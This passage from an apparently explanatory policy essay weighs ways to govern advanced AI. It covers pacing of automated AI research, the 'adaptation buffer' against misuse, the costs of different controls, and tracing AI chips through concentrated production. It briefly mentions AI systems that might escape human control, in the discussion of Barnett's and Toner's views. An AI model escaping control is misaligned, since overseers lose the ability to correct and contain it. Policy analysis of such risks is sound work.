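Restraint also means giving up benefits, perhaps including new medicines. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional version called "pacing". Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a developer crossed one of those thresholds, governments would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI. This would give up less than an immediate halt, but officials would have to recognise the threshold in time. Barnett thinks there may be no clear warning before the point of no return and recommends preparing early.

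### Using the delay to prepare

The opposing view is that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do, so society should prepare for them. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two goals. One is to control the most advanced models, which need huge numbers of chips. The other is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, away from everyone who might misuse it. The second goal gets steadily harder because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Within a couple of years, work that once needed a leading computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip.

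Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that supervising smaller and smaller developers would be difficult and undesirable.

Toner proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Governments could use it to help power companies improve their defences, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with such shocks, which would help officials decide where to spend first.

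Much of this preparation would still work if computer security failed. A mask in a warehouse works even if someone hacks the inventory system, though delivery may be slower. Other measures are more vulnerable to hacking. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, but an intruder might be able to turn off the screening.

The most serious objection is that the buffer depends on secrecy. Closed models are currently months ahead of open-weight ones, which is enough time to fix many software flaws but usually not enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine. A thief who copies the best model on the day it is finished faces no delay. If the thief is a government that keeps the model to itself, the buffer may still work against terrorists, but it doesn't protect against that government.

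Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has little experience of adapting to machines that escape human control. She is closer to Barnett on that danger than her essay's title suggests. She thinks chip export controls can help limit who trains the most advanced models, and supports modest delays in releasing new abilities. The two approaches are compatible, since slower training of the most advanced models would give society more time to prepare.

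### What these controls cost

Digital controls are attractive partly because they are cheap and precise. Worldwide location checks on chips might cost a few million dollars a year, while the MATCH Act alone puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Network taps could in principle show what a chip computed, which factory inspectors cannot determine.

| Control | Main cost | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
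| Factory and equipment controls | Lost sales and disputes with allies | Years before training |
| Counting chips | Foreign inspectors in commercial and perhaps military sites | Before and during training |
| Satellites and electricity records | Many false leads | Usually once construction has begun |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Leaked secrets and danger to staff | Once enough people know |
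| Liability and insurance | Lawsuits and higher prices | Mostly after harm |
| Limits on training | Benefits that people give up or receive later | Before a dangerous model exists |
| Adaptation | Public spending on threats that may not appear | Before and after harm |

Some of the more expensive controls are worth having anyway, because a mistake in a cheap digital control could affect every chip at once. Sabotage also works when security is weak, but it risks a war.

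### Is computing too widespread to govern?

Sceptics doubt that these controls can work for long, because millions of AI chips are already in use, developers can split training across small sites, and ordinary gaming chips keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips out of their analysis. They also conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

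Ownership and production of AI chips are still concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That remainder is still large, since a million H100-equivalents working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, but the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners.

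The concentration of chip production therefore makes future chips easier to control than existing ones. If inspectors track all new production, the hidden stock can't grow, and its chips will gradually wear out or become outdated. But better algorithms make each hidden chip more useful, so the outcome depends on which happens faster. The argument from concentration is convincing for now for the largest models, which still need many thousands of chips. It is much weaker for a given dangerous ability that may soon need only a few chips, where governance has to rely more on adaptation.

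Governments can begin counting the chips that leave existing factories without waiting for a new kind of chip. Ansari cites an estimate that building governance features into AI chips would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough of those chips were in use. Chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that, which is a reason to start at the factories.
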